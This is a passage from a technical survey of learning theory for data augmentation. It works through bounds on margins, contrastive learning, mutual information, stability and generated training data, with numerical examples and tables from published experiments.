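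However, a copy can also have a high loss because it is unrecognisable. As training went on, the rule increasingly chose coarser colours combined with a colour change, although a network trained with that combination reached only 89.1 per cent on CIFAR-10. The rule chose rotation followed by shearing less and less often, although that combination gave 93.4 per cent.

### How many perturbed copies produce a margin

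The *margin* of a classifier is the smallest distance from any training example to the decision boundary. A linear classifier can label every training example correctly and still have a margin of zero if its boundary touches one of them. Copies scattered around each example can rule out such boundaries. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) study how many copies this takes and how far from the originals they should be. They look for a margin that holds for *every* linear classifier that makes no errors on the augmented data, so the answer does not depend on which one training selects.

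In $d$ dimensions, guaranteeing a positive margin requires at least $d+1$ added points. That many are enough if the best boundary is already known and the points can be placed accordingly. Random copies are far less efficient. If each copy lies at distance $r$ from its original in a random direction, then in 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST image, its distance to a given boundary typically changes by only $r/\sqrt{784}$, or $r/28$, because a random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary.

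This makes short moves very weak. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the guaranteed margin from $m$ random copies is at most

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(m/\delta)}{d}}.$$

For a million copies in 784 dimensions and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is $0.21r$. Raising it to $r$ would take about $10^{169}$ copies.

Moving copies farther from the originals helps until copies from the two classes mix. Let $\gamma^*$ be the largest margin that any linear classifier has on the originals. Rajput and colleagues prove that, for two examples with opposite labels, the copies are unlikely to be linearly separable if the radius $r$ exceeds about $15\sqrt d\,\gamma^*$ and the positive example has at least $16d$ copies. In 784 dimensions, this radius is about $420\gamma^*$.

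Between these extremes they prove a positive result. With $M$ copies of each example, a guaranteed margin of

$$\frac{r}{2\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/d)}{d}}$$

is likely if $M$ is at least a constant times $d$ and $r$ is somewhat smaller than $\gamma^*\sqrt{d/\ln M}$. Taking $M=d^2$, or about 615,000 copies per example, allows a radius of $5.4\gamma^*$ and guarantees a margin of $0.18\gamma^*$. With a radius of only $\gamma^*$, the same formula guarantees $0.03\gamma^*$.

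The distance term makes the bound vacuous at this useful radius. With two examples of opposite labels $2\gamma^*$ apart, $L$ must be at least about $1/(2\gamma^*)$, so for $\Delta=5.4\gamma^*$ the term $2L\Delta$ is at least about 5.4. The term is this large because the pairwise distance counts the whole length of each move, although only the small part towards the boundary can do harm.

The number of copies is unrealistic. Rajput and colleagues also note that crops, flips and rotations often fall outside their framework because these transformations move images too far. The researchers extend their results to some non-linear classifiers, including nearest-neighbour rules, with margins of a similar size.

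### Contrastive learning and its two distances

Contrastive learning trains a representation without labels. From each image it produces two random copies, or *views*, and trains the network $f$ to give them similar vectors. At the same time it pushes them away from views of other images, the *negatives*. For a view $x$, a second view $x^+$ of the same image and negatives $x_1,\dots,x_K$, the usual loss is

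$$-\log\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)}+\sum_{k}e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_k)}}.$$

A developer then uses labelled data to train a linear classifier on the representations. Without augmentation, the two views would be identical and trivial to match, so the method depends on moving copies away from their originals.

Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, bound the risk of this classifier on ordinary images. Their bound contains two distances between representations:

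- $D_{\text{image}}$ is the largest distance between any two views of one image, averaged over images.
- $D_{\text{class}}$ compares two different images of one class. It is the distance from a random view of one image to the *nearest* view of the other, averaged over views and pairs of images.

Let $R_{\text{con}}$ be the expected contrastive loss, $C$ the number of negatives that happen to share the class of $x$, and $\tau$ the probability that there is at least one. For a classifier that compares each image with the mean representation of every class, the bound on the expected cross-entropy loss is

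$$\text{risk}\le\frac{1}{1-\tau}\Big[R_{\text{con}}-\tau\,\mathbb E\log(C+1)+D_{\text{class}}+5D_{\text{image}}\Big].$$

$D_{\text{image}}$ plays much the same role as the pairwise distance. $D_{\text{class}}$ is new. It can fall when augmentation gets stronger, because an image with more possible views is more likely to have one that resembles a view of another image.

For any fixed representation, though, the factor of 5 removes this trade-off. Let $D_0$ be the average distance between two originals of one class. If the original is among the possible views of an image, the triangle inequality gives $D_0\le D_{\text{class}}+2D_{\text{image}}$, so $D_{\text{class}}+5D_{\text{image}}$ is at least $D_0+3D_{\text{image}}$. Without augmentation the sum is $D_0$, so the distance part of the bound is again smallest with no augmentation.

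Suppose two images of one class have representations at 0 and 1 on a line, and the augmentation leaves each image unchanged half of the time and otherwise turns it into a shared view at 0.5. Then $D_{\text{image}}=0.5$ and $D_{\text{class}}=0.25$. The weighted sum rises from 1 to 2.75, whereas an unweighted sum would fall from 1 to 0.75.

Cui and colleagues reduce the factor to 1 by assuming that the representation of an original equals the average over its views. But their proof also requires all representations to have length 1, and an average of unit vectors has length 1 only if they are identical. $D_{\text{image}}$ is then 0 and $D_{\text{class}}$ equals $D_0$, so no trade-off remains. Augmentation can still lower the bound by changing which representation the network learns, but the theorem does not describe that change.

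### What crops and colour changes do to the distances

Cui and colleagues model an image as a set of areas, such as the wheels and windshield of a car, to explain why stronger augmentation moves the two distances in opposite directions. Each area has its own distribution of pixel values. A small crop of one car may show only a wheel, and some crop of another car will also show a wheel. In the model, the distance between these crops is at most $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures the pixel noise over the whole crop. A larger crop tends to include several areas that don't line up between the two cars, which adds a term for the differences between areas.

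For crops resized to 32 by 32 pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each colour channel, $2\sigma$ is about 11. If a quarter of the pixels belong to a second area whose mean colour differs by 0.5, the extra term is 8. So smaller crops lower the limit on $D_{\text{class}}$. They also raise $D_{\text{image}}$, because with two small crops of the same car, one may show a wheel and the other a windshield.

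In the model, a colour change multiplies each channel by a random factor. This raises $D_{\text{image}}$, since one view can be much brighter than another, but it can lower $D_{\text{class}}$ by matching the brightness of two different cars. Cui and colleagues conclude that the limit for single-area crops falls from $2\sigma$ to $\sigma$, but they use a separate factor for every pixel, while the model has only one per channel. The halving does not follow, because a single factor can correct an overall difference in brightness but can't remove the noise in individual pixels.

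They measured the distance between views of one image and the distance between different images of one class on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs. They varied the crop size and the probability of a colour change one at a time. On raw pixels, smaller crops and more frequent colour changes raised the first distance and lowered the second. They then trained a ResNet-18 network for each setting with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, and measured the same distances between representations. Both distances shrank during training, but the order of the settings stayed the same.

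The setting with the smallest sum of the two distances also gave the highest accuracy, for both crops and colour changes and on both datasets. This is the most direct evidence here that an intermediate distance is best, but it supports the unweighted sum, not the proven bound with its factor of 5. Because a separate network was trained for each setting, it is also unclear whether the smaller sum caused the higher accuracy or a better representation caused both.

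The bound doesn't constrain accuracy in these experiments. With batches of 1,024 images from 100 classes, nearly every batch contains a negative of the same class. Even counting only one view of each other image, $1/(1-\tau)$ is about 29,000, while the classifier's loss can't exceed 6.6. Cui and colleagues point out that other treatments of shared classes could replace this part of the bound.

*Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong, Ledent and colleagues, 2024) bounds only the gap between the contrastive loss on training data and on new data. Both kinds of data come from the same process, so the bound includes no term for the distance between views. Such distances appear in bounds that connect the contrastive loss to classification of ordinary images.

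### Overlapping views

Earlier theories concerned whether views of different images coincide. In 2021, HaoChen and colleagues proposed an *augmentation graph*. Its nodes are all possible views, and the weight of the edge between two views is the probability that one image produces both. Wang and colleagues made a similar argument about *augmentation overlap* the same year, and *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) develops it further.

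Suppose cars A and B share a view of a wheel, cars B and C share a view of a headlight, and training gives all views of one image the same vector. A and B then have the same vector because of the wheel, and B and C because of the headlight, so all three cars have the same vector even though the training data contained no labels. With weak augmentation, the cars would share no views, and nothing would bring their vectors together. With very strong augmentation, a car and a truck may also share a view of a wheel, which would merge the two classes in the same way.

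$D_{\text{class}}$ doesn't measure this last problem because it compares only images of the same class. If an augmentation turned every image into a plain grey square, both distances would be 0. Only the contrastive loss would get worse, rising to $\log(K+1)$, the value for a network that can't tell any images apart.

Cui and colleagues object to requiring exact overlap because two real photographs hardly ever produce exactly the same view, especially when training uses only two views of each. Their bound uses distance instead. Huang and colleagues had also used distances in 2023, in a theory of how concentrated augmented data are. They call an augmentation *concentrated* if most images of a class have views close to those of the others, and their bound depends on the largest such distance within the class. A single unusual pair can determine this maximum, whereas $D_{\text{class}}$ is an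 average.

Zhang and colleagues also use the overlap theory to derive a measure of representation quality that needs no labels, and they report that it agrees well with accuracy on later tasks. All these theories assume that two views show the same thing, and strong augmentation can undermine that assumption. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Contrastive Learning with Variable Similarity*, warn that strong augmentation may distort the content so much that matching the views misleads training.

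### Affinity and diversity

For supervised training, the main measurements of augmentation strength against accuracy use the behaviour of a network instead of a distance between examples. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, and recorded two quantities for each:

- **Affinity** is the accuracy of a network on augmented validation images minus its accuracy on the ordinary ones, after training without the augmentation. If the accuracies are 72 and 90 per cent, the affinity is −18 points.
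- **Diversity** is the final training loss of a network trained *with* the augmentation.

Neither affinity nor diversity predicted test accuracy on its own. Accuracy was higher with higher-affinity augmentations when diversity was similar, and generally higher with more diverse ones when affinity was similar. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues rotated images by 60 degrees and raised the probability of rotation from 10 to 90 per cent, affinity fell steadily, but accuracy was highest at an intermediate probability.

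If each error has a loss of 1, the negative of affinity estimates the difference between a model's risk on augmented data and its risk on ordinary data. $\Gamma$ is the largest such difference in the class, so it must be at least as large as this estimate, apart from sampling error. On CIFAR-10, rotating half of the images by 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 points, which makes the term $2\Gamma$ in the excess-risk bound at least about 0.30. Yet this augmentation raised test accuracy by more than 2 points, from 89.7 per cent without it. Blanking out a 16-pixel square gave a similar result. The bound was far too pessimistic about both augmentations, even though this calculation doesn't involve Lipschitz constants or a choice of metric.

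Diversity is harder to interpret, because wrong labels and unrecognisable images also raise the training loss. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that a search only for the highest training loss would select augmentations that erase all information from the images. Measuring diversity also takes a full training run, after which the test accuracy can be measured directly.

In a further experiment, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues applied each augmentation to the training set once and trained on the fixed result, instead of drawing new copies throughout training. Almost every augmentation then gave lower accuracy than no augmentation, and none gave a clear gain. Fixed copies were also always worse than fresh random ones. Both procedures have the same distribution of copies and the same pairwise and Wasserstein distances. The difference in accuracy must therefore come from the number of distinct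 copies, which determines how closely training approximates the averaged loss.

The best distance may also change during training. Turning every image upside down throughout training cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 50 per cent. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did this only for the first third of training and then switched to the original images, final accuracy was higher than without augmentation.

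*DivAug* (2021) tested these ideas with another measure, *variance diversity*, which is based on how much a network's outputs vary across augmented copies of the same image. This is close to the variance within orbits that averaging removes under exact invariance. Accuracy gains generally increased with variance diversity, but augmentations with higher variance diversity tended to have lower affinity. *DivAug* suggests that there may be a best compromise between the two but leaves open how to find it.

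## Bounds that depend on the training algorithm, and data from generative models

A Rademacher bound holds for every model in a class, so the worst model determines its value even if training never returns that model. Other bounds use properties of the training algorithm. Mutual-information bounds depend on how much information a trained model contains about its training data, and stability bounds depend on how much the model changes when one training example changes. Stability bounds also exist for data from a generative model, which imitates the training set as a whole instead of altering individual examples.

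### Mutual information

The *mutual information* of two random variables is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$I(X;Y)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{XY}\,\|\,P_X\otimes P_Y\big).$$

It is zero if the variables are independent, and it is large if one of them says a lot about the other. Let $S$ be the training sample and $\hat f$ the trained model. Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that, for losses between 0 and 1, the average generalisation gap is at most

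$$\sqrt{\frac{I(S;\hat f)}{2N}}.$$

An algorithm that always returns the same model has zero mutual information, and its average gap is also zero. The two rules "always answer 1" and "always answer 0" give a less trivial example, again with 100 labels of which 60 per cent are 1 on average. Training picks the wrong rule in only about 1.7 per cent of samples, so the choice of rule carries very little information about the sample. The mutual information is 0.085, which limits the average gap to 0.02, while the true average gap is about 0.004. The complexity term of the Rademacher bound is 0.08, because it also covers the rule that training hardly ever picks.

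### A bound with three terms

*The geometry of invariant learning* extends this result to augmented data. Suppose a developer draws $M$ transformations $T_1,\dots,T_M$ and applies all of them to each of the $N$ originals. The gap is the model's risk on ordinary examples minus its average loss on the $NM$ copies. It splits into three parts. The first two come from the Rademacher proof, where $u_1$ is the difference between ordinary and transformed risk, and $u_2$ is the difference between transformed risk and the augmented training loss. The third is the error from estimating the augmented loss with only $M$ transformations.

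Each difference supplies one term of the bound. With $D_T$ for the distribution of transformed examples, the average gap is at most

$$R\Big(\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,D_T)}+\frac1N\sum_i\sqrt{2I(z_i;\hat f)}+\frac1{NM}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\sqrt{2I(T_j;\hat f\mid z_i)}\Big).$$

The constant $R$ comes from assuming that, for any fixed model, the loss is *$R$-sub-Gaussian*, which roughly means that its deviations from the mean are no more extreme than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. This must hold both across transformed examples in general and across the copies of any single example. Losses between 0 and 1 satisfy both conditions with $R=1/2$.

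A second version of the theorem uses the mutual information with the whole sample, $I(S;\hat f)$, which can be infinite if training is deterministic and the parameters are real numbers. The version with single examples may still be finite in that case. The last term is zero if training uses every transformation in the group, because the choice of transformations is then not random.

Only the last two terms depend on the training algorithm. The divergence covers every possible model, so the mutual-information bound is at least as pessimistic as a Rademacher bound when it comes to the difference between original and augmented data. Like total variation, the divergence does not depend on how far the copies move, and adding even a tiny amount of continuous noise to digital photographs makes it infinite. But if each example stays unchanged with probability one half, the divergence is at most $\ln2$,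 however distant the other copies are. This limits the first term to 0.59 for losses between 0 and 1.

### What happens as the copies move further

The paper relates all three terms to a *group diameter*, the largest expected distance between any example and its copy. It is defined like the pairwise distance $\Delta$, but takes the maximum over examples instead of the average.

- **Divergence.** If the data have a smooth density, and the density of the transformed data is at least $c$ everywhere, the divergence is at most proportional to the diameter divided by $c$. For photographs $c$ would have to be extremely small, since almost every random combination of pixel values is static.
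- **Dependence on the training set.** Under exact invariance, averaging over copies can only lower the mutual information between an example and the model. Larger moves should lower it further, but the paper gives no formula for this in terms of distance.
- **Sensitivity to the augmentation.** If small changes to a copy have little effect on the trained model, the mutual information between the transformations and the model is at most proportional to the diameter, given a further condition on densities.

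The divergence and the sensitivity enter the bound under a square root, so making the moves four times smaller only halves these limits.

The paper also works through an example in which all the terms have exact formulas. The task is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian distribution, and the augmentation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $t$. Training returns the average of all noisy copies. For the table, the data are one-dimensional with variance 1, there are 100 originals and ten noise values that all originals share, and the loss is the squared error with a cap of 10, so $R=5$. (The formula printed for the second term leaves out a factor of $N^2$ that appears when one follows the paper's own derivation, and the table includes it.)

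| Noise $t$ | Divergence | Dependence on the training set | Sensitivity to the augmentation | Bound | Actual average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 1.36 | 2.4 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.15 | 1.54 | 3.9 | −0.71 |

The second term falls as expected, because noise hides the influence of any single example. The other two rise by much more, so the bound is again smallest with no augmentation. The sensitivity term is high because all the originals share the same ten noise values. With fresh noise for each copy, it would be only about 0.005 at $t=0.1$, but the divergence would still outweigh the reduction. The actual gap becomes negative with stronger noise because noisy training copies are harder to predict than ordinary new examples.

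### Experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST

The experiments used small convolutional networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. At strength $a$, the augmentation rotated images by up to $10a$ degrees and shifted them by up to a fraction $a$ of their width. Each image had ten copies, and the results are averages, usually over five runs.

The estimated bound increased with augmentation strength and followed the measured gap. The divergence made up most of the bound. According to the text, moderate augmentation lowered the mutual information between model and data, but the figure caption describes both mutual-information terms as relatively stable. There is therefore only weak evidence for the benefit that the second term is supposed to capture.

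The estimates are also not guaranteed to be upper bounds. The researchers estimated mutual information by training a neural network whose objective is a *lower* bound on the true value. If an estimate is too low, the resulting "bound" can be smaller than the true one, and it may look tight for that reason. They estimated the divergence with a classifier trained to tell originals from copies, so the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the classifier was trained.

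### Stability, and why generated data are not independent

A training algorithm is *$\beta_n$-uniformly stable* if replacing one of its $n$ training examples changes the resulting model's loss on any example by at most $\beta_n$. For example, if the model is the average of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is the distance from that average, replacing one number changes any loss by at most $1/n$. When $\beta_n$ is small, the model can't depend much on any one training example, so its generalisation gap should be small. If the loss counts classification errors, there may be no useful $\beta_n$, because replacing one training example can make a correct prediction wrong and change the loss by 1.

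The usual stability bounds assume independent examples. In *generative data augmentation*, a developer fits a generative model to the training set and adds samples from it. Replacing one original example changes the generator, which can change every generated example. This dependence is worse than that between copies of a photograph, because replacing a photograph affects only its own copies. GRATIN's sampled hidden vectors have the same problem as the generated examples.

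For example, suppose a developer estimates a mean from 100 Gaussian observations with variance 1. The developer fits a Gaussian with the sample mean and variance 1, draws another 100 observations from it, and averages all 200. If all 200 were independent draws from the true distribution, the expected squared error would be 0.005. But the generated observations are centred on the sample mean, so they repeat its error and add noise of their own. The expected squared error is therefore 0.0125, compared with 0.01 for the original observations alone.

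### How the share of generated data weights the bias

Let $\alpha$ be the number of generated examples per real example. Generated data then make up a share $p=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the training set. Write $\text{risk}_G(f)$ for a model's expected loss on generated examples. The expected loss on the mixture differs from the ordinary risk by

$$(1-p)\,\text{risk}(f)+p\,\text{risk}_G(f)-\text{risk}(f)=p\,\big[\text{risk}_G(f)-\text{risk}(f)\big].$$

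So if the risks on real and generated data differ by at most $\Gamma_G$ for every model in the class, the bias is at most $p\,\Gamma_G$ in the bound on the gap. It is at most $2p\,\Gamma_G$ in the bound on the excess risk, which, as before, includes the difference twice.

| Generated per real example | Share of generated data | Weight in the excess-risk bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
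| 4 | 80% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 89% | 1.78 |

The weight can't exceed 2, and it reaches 1 when there is one generated example per real one. Going from four to eight generated examples per real one adds only 0.18.

### A stability bound for generated data

Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, bound the gap for a stable algorithm trained on such a mixture. Let $n=(1+\alpha)N$ be the total number of examples, and $\mathrm{TV}$ the total variation between the real and generated distributions. Let $\eta$ be the largest change, also in total variation, in the distribution of the whole generated set when one real example changes. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and ignoring constant factors, the absolute value of the gap is at most

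$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\mathrm{TV}+\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sqrt{\alpha N}}{1+\alpha}\,\beta_n\Big)\sqrt{\ln\tfrac1\delta}+\frac{\beta_n\big(\ln N+\alpha\ln(\alpha N)\big)+\eta\ln N}{1+\alpha}\,\ln\tfrac1\delta.$$

The bound contains a $1/\sqrt n$ term, where $n$ is the enlarged sample size. Using the enlarged size was a mistake for augmented copies, but it is valid here because the generator's samples are drawn independently once the generator is fixed. The other terms account for errors in the generator and for its dependence on the training set.

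We can check this with a "generator" that only returns random training examples. If the inputs are continuous, the total variation distance between its output and the real distribution is 1, the maximum. With one generated example per real one, $\eta$ is about 0.63, the probability that a given original appears at least once in the generated set. For $N=1{,}000$ and 95 per cent confidence, the term with $\eta$ is then above 6, so the bound is useless, as it should be when the generated data only duplicates the originals.

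Zheng and colleagues suggest choosing the number of generated examples that minimises the bound. More samples reduce $1/\sqrt n$ but give more weight to the generator's error. For the bound to fall at all, both $\mathrm{TV}$ and $\eta\ln N$ must be small compared with $1/\sqrt N$. This is hard to achieve, because even the simple Gaussian generator above has an average total variation distance of about $0.3/\sqrt N$ from the true distribution. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* reports that in Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, generated images could raise accuracy without standard augmentation but could lower it with standard augmentation.

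### A Wasserstein error and two tables of data

*On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* keeps Rademacher complexity and measures the generator's error by a Wasserstein distance within each class. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest of these distances. With generated data as a share $p$ of the training distribution, the theorem limits the excess risk to

$$2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\ell\circ\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}+p\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

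The last term should be $2pL\varepsilon$, because the proof uses the bound $pL\varepsilon$ twice, as in the derivation above, but the theorem includes it only once. The proof also treats the mixture as $n$ independent draws, which is wrong if the generator and the classifier learn from the same data.

The experiments concern rare classes in tabular data. One dataset has 30,000 credit-card customers, 22 per cent of whom defaulted. The other has 581,012 patches of forest in seven classes, the rarest of which makes up less than half a per cent of the patches. The researchers used 80 per cent of each dataset for training and added samples from one of two generative adversarial networks, a standard conditional network (CGAN) or one that trains its generator to reduce a Wasserstein distance (CWGAN-GP). They compared both networks with repeating rare-class examples and with SMOTE, which interpolates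 between neighbouring rare-class examples.

The table shows the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. Each score is the mean over two classifiers and three runs. The networks use an augmentation strength of 0.5, and the two simpler methods use their best strength.

| Augmentation | Credit cards: distance | Credit cards: F1 | Forest: distance | Forest: F1 |
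|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.672 | – | 0.773 |
| CGAN | 27,408 | 0.675 | 0.123 | 0.751 |
| CWGAN-GP | 3,715 | 0.674 | 0.107 | 0.730 |
| Repeated examples | – | 0.681 | – | 0.789 |
| SMOTE | – | 0.678 | – | 0.790 |

CWGAN-GP came closer than CGAN to the real distribution on both datasets but did not lead to better classification on either. On the forest data, it did worse than CGAN at every strength, and both did worse than no augmentation. The study reports no significant difference between the two networks, but its test compares only three runs. With three pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is 0.25, so it could not have found a significant difference.

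The averages also hide a large difference between the classifiers. On the forest data at the same strength, a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, had an F1 score of 0.791 with no augmentation, 0.792 with CGAN and 0.791 with CWGAN-GP. A small neural network scored 0.754, 0.711 and 0.668. Decision trees jump from one answer to another at fixed thresholds, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for the random forest, even though the generated data did not harm it.

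The study argues that its results partly support the theory because the distances measured on the credit-card data grew with augmentation strength. But in the theorem, $\varepsilon$ is a property of the generator and doesn't depend on how many samples a developer adds. The range reported for CGAN, from 89,924 to 166,518, is also several times the distance in the study's own table, and the study doesn't explain the difference. The theorem also assumes that generated data have the same class proportions as real data, but augmenting rare classes is meant to change those proportions.

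### Image generators without external data

Many image generators learn from huge external datasets, so if their images make a classifier more accurate, the gain may come from that extra data. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* rules this out by training each generator from scratch on the classifier's own training set. It combines four generators with four classifiers on six image datasets. The full training sets range from 6,306 skin images to 54,000 images for MNIST, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 45,000 each. The number of generated images per real image varies from 0.2 to 8.

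The study derives a bound on the excess risk by applying Zheng and colleagues' result twice, once to the trained classifier and once to a hypothetical algorithm that is perfectly stable because it returns the best model whatever the data. This doubles the weight of the total variation to $2\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, consistent with the derivation above. The bound also includes the training error, because the networks minimise cross-entropy and may not reach the lowest possible error on their training data.

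Nobody can compute the total variation between two distributions of images, but any classifier gives a lower bound on it. If a classifier's error rate is 10 per cent on real images and 27 per cent on generated ones, the total variation is at least 0.17. For each generator, the study takes the largest difference over 36 classifiers. On CIFAR-100 this bound is 0.70 for a variational autoencoder (VAE), which produces blurry images, and 0.17 for a diffusion model (DDPM), which turns noise into an image in many small steps.

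The next table gives the mean test accuracy on CIFAR-100, in per cent, over three runs. The last column shows a control that adds ordinary augmented copies instead of generated images.

| Classifier | Real images only | Plus 45,000 from VAE | Plus 45,000 from DDPM | Plus 360,000 from DDPM | Plus 45,000 ordinary copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 47.3 | 65.7 | 46.6 |
| Swin-T | 58.7 | 58.6 | 63.9 | 72.2 | 61.4 |
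| ViT | 58.7 | 59.0 | 63.1 | 73.1 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 72.6 | 75.9 | 77.1 | 76.9 |

The bound correctly predicts some of the ordering. The generator with the larger estimated distance helps less or does more harm. Accuracy also can't rise by more than the excess risk of the classifier trained on real images alone, and ResNet-18, the most accurate classifier, gains least. This second prediction is weak, though, because it allows gains of up to 58 points for ConvNeXt-V2 and 23 for ResNet-18.

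The bound does not match the size of the effect, or even its direction. With 360,000 images from DDPM, the term for total variation is at least $1.78\times0.17=0.30$. Ignoring constants, the larger sample lowers the deviation term only from 0.008 to 0.003. The bound therefore gets much worse, while ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy rises by 24 points. Replacing total variation with a Wasserstein distance would not help, since the estimate of 0.17, like affinity, comes directly from a difference in risk. The study uses the bound only to interpret trends.

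Part of the gain may come from longer training. The number of passes through the data was fixed, so a classifier with eight generated images per real one took nine times as many training steps. Ordinary augmented copies reached most of the largest gains with the same number of steps. Generated images also can't contain information about the real distribution that the training set lacks. A generator can add only the assumptions about what images look like that are built into its architecture and training objective.

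On MNIST, two measures of how close generated images are to real ones ranked VAE and DDPM in opposite orders. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a popular measure of image quality, compares images in the feature space of a pretrained network. It ranked VAE worst of the four generators, with a score of 20.9 compared with 5.0 for DDPM (lower is better). The classifiers ranked VAE as closer, with estimated lower bounds on the total variation of 0.03 for VAE and 0.13 for DDPM. ResNet-18's accuracy was also better with VAE. With one generated image per real one, it reached 99.64 per cent with VAE and 99.25 with DDPM, compared with 99.58 without either. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the estimated bounds and the accuracy gains share some of the same test errors.

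The study also varied the amount of real data and retrained the generators for each amount. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent with and without adding one generated image per real image. The generator is VP-SDE, which is closely related to DDPM.

| Classifier | 9,000 real | 9,000 real + 9,000 generated | 45,000 real | 45,000 real + 45,000 generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 61.0 | 71.0 | 82.5 | 86.8 |
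| Swin-T | 68.6 | 75.7 | 87.7 | 90.5 |
| ViT | 69.7 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.2 | 86.3 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

All four classifiers gained more with 9,000 real images, even though the generator was worse, with an estimated lower limit on the total variation of 0.13 instead of 0.03. In the bound, this increase of 0.10 is much larger than the extra saving of about 0.003 in the deviation term. On CIFAR-100, two classifiers gained more with less real data and two gained less.

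The results on skin images show that even a very large total variation does not always reduce accuracy. One of the seven classes contains two thirds of the real images, but the added images were spread equally over all seven. This difference alone makes the total variation between the added and real images more than 0.5, whichever method produced the added ones. With eight added images per real one, the corresponding term in the bound is about 0.9 or more. Ordinary augmented copies nevertheless raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.4 to 80.4 per cent, and images from VP-SDE raised it to 82.8, while images from DDPM lowered it to 77.2.

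## How tight the bounds are, and what they say for small training sets

The Rademacher complexity of a class of models usually shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of original examples, but the distance term does not depend on $N$. The bounds therefore favour an augmentation that changes the data distribution only on small training sets, up to a size that a short calculation gives.

### The break-even sample size

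Suppose the ordinary losses have complexity $C/\sqrt N$, augmentation multiplies it by a factor $\rho<1$, and $D$ is the distance between the original and augmented distributions. The deviation term is the same with and without augmentation, so we can leave it out. The rest of the excess-risk bound is

$$\frac{2C}{\sqrt N}\ \text{ without augmentation and }\ \frac{2\rho C}{\sqrt N}+2LD\ \text{ with it.}$$

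The two are equal at

$$N^*=\Big(\frac{(1-\rho)\,C}{LD}\Big)^2.$$

With $C=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and $LD=0.02$, the break-even point is 625 examples:

| Original examples | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 625 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Halving $LD$ raises the break-even point to 2,500. Under exact invariance $LD$ is zero, and the bound favours augmentation at every sample size.

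$D$ has to be a distance between distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance. With the pairwise distance, the augmented bound is never the lower one, so there is no break-even point.

The formula also breaks down for very small samples, because losses between 0 and 1 have a complexity of at most 0.5. With $C=20$, $\rho=0.8$ and 100 examples, it gives a complexity of 2 without augmentation and 1.6 with it, but both may actually be 0.5, in which case augmentation has no benefit. The augmented complexity drops below 0.5 only after about 1,000 examples. For a very flexible class of models, the bounds may therefore favour augmentation only between a lower and an upper sample size.

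Most importantly, the two upper bounds cross at 625 examples, but the actual errors may cross at a very different number, which the bounds don't locate. If $LD$ is 0.02 but augmentation adds only 0.002 to the error, and the rest of the calculation is exact, the errors cross at 62,500 examples. In the earlier example with two swapped variables, the exact errors crossed at 50 examples, so real break-even points do exist.

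*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for generated examples. A generator's error shrinks with more data, but with $p$ features it typically shrinks only as the number of examples to the power $-1/p$. With ten features, halving that error takes about 1,000 times as much data, while halving $C/\sqrt N$ takes four times as much. Generated examples can therefore help when the classifier is complex for the amount of data available. They can't improve the rate for large samples unless the generator's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$.

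### The graph theorem in numbers

MUTAG, the smallest dataset used by Abbahaddou and colleagues, has only about 150 training graphs. At 95 per cent confidence, the deviation term in their theorem, $5\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)/N}$, is 1.21. The excess risk can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative even without the complexity and distance terms. The deviation term stays above 1 until there are about 220 training graphs.

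The next table gives this term for six of their datasets, next to the smaller term $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/N}$ from the derivation with five differences:

| Dataset | Training graphs | Published term | Smaller term |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 150 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| IMDB-BIN | 800 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| PROTEINS | 890 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| DD | 942 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| IMDB-MUL | 1,200 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
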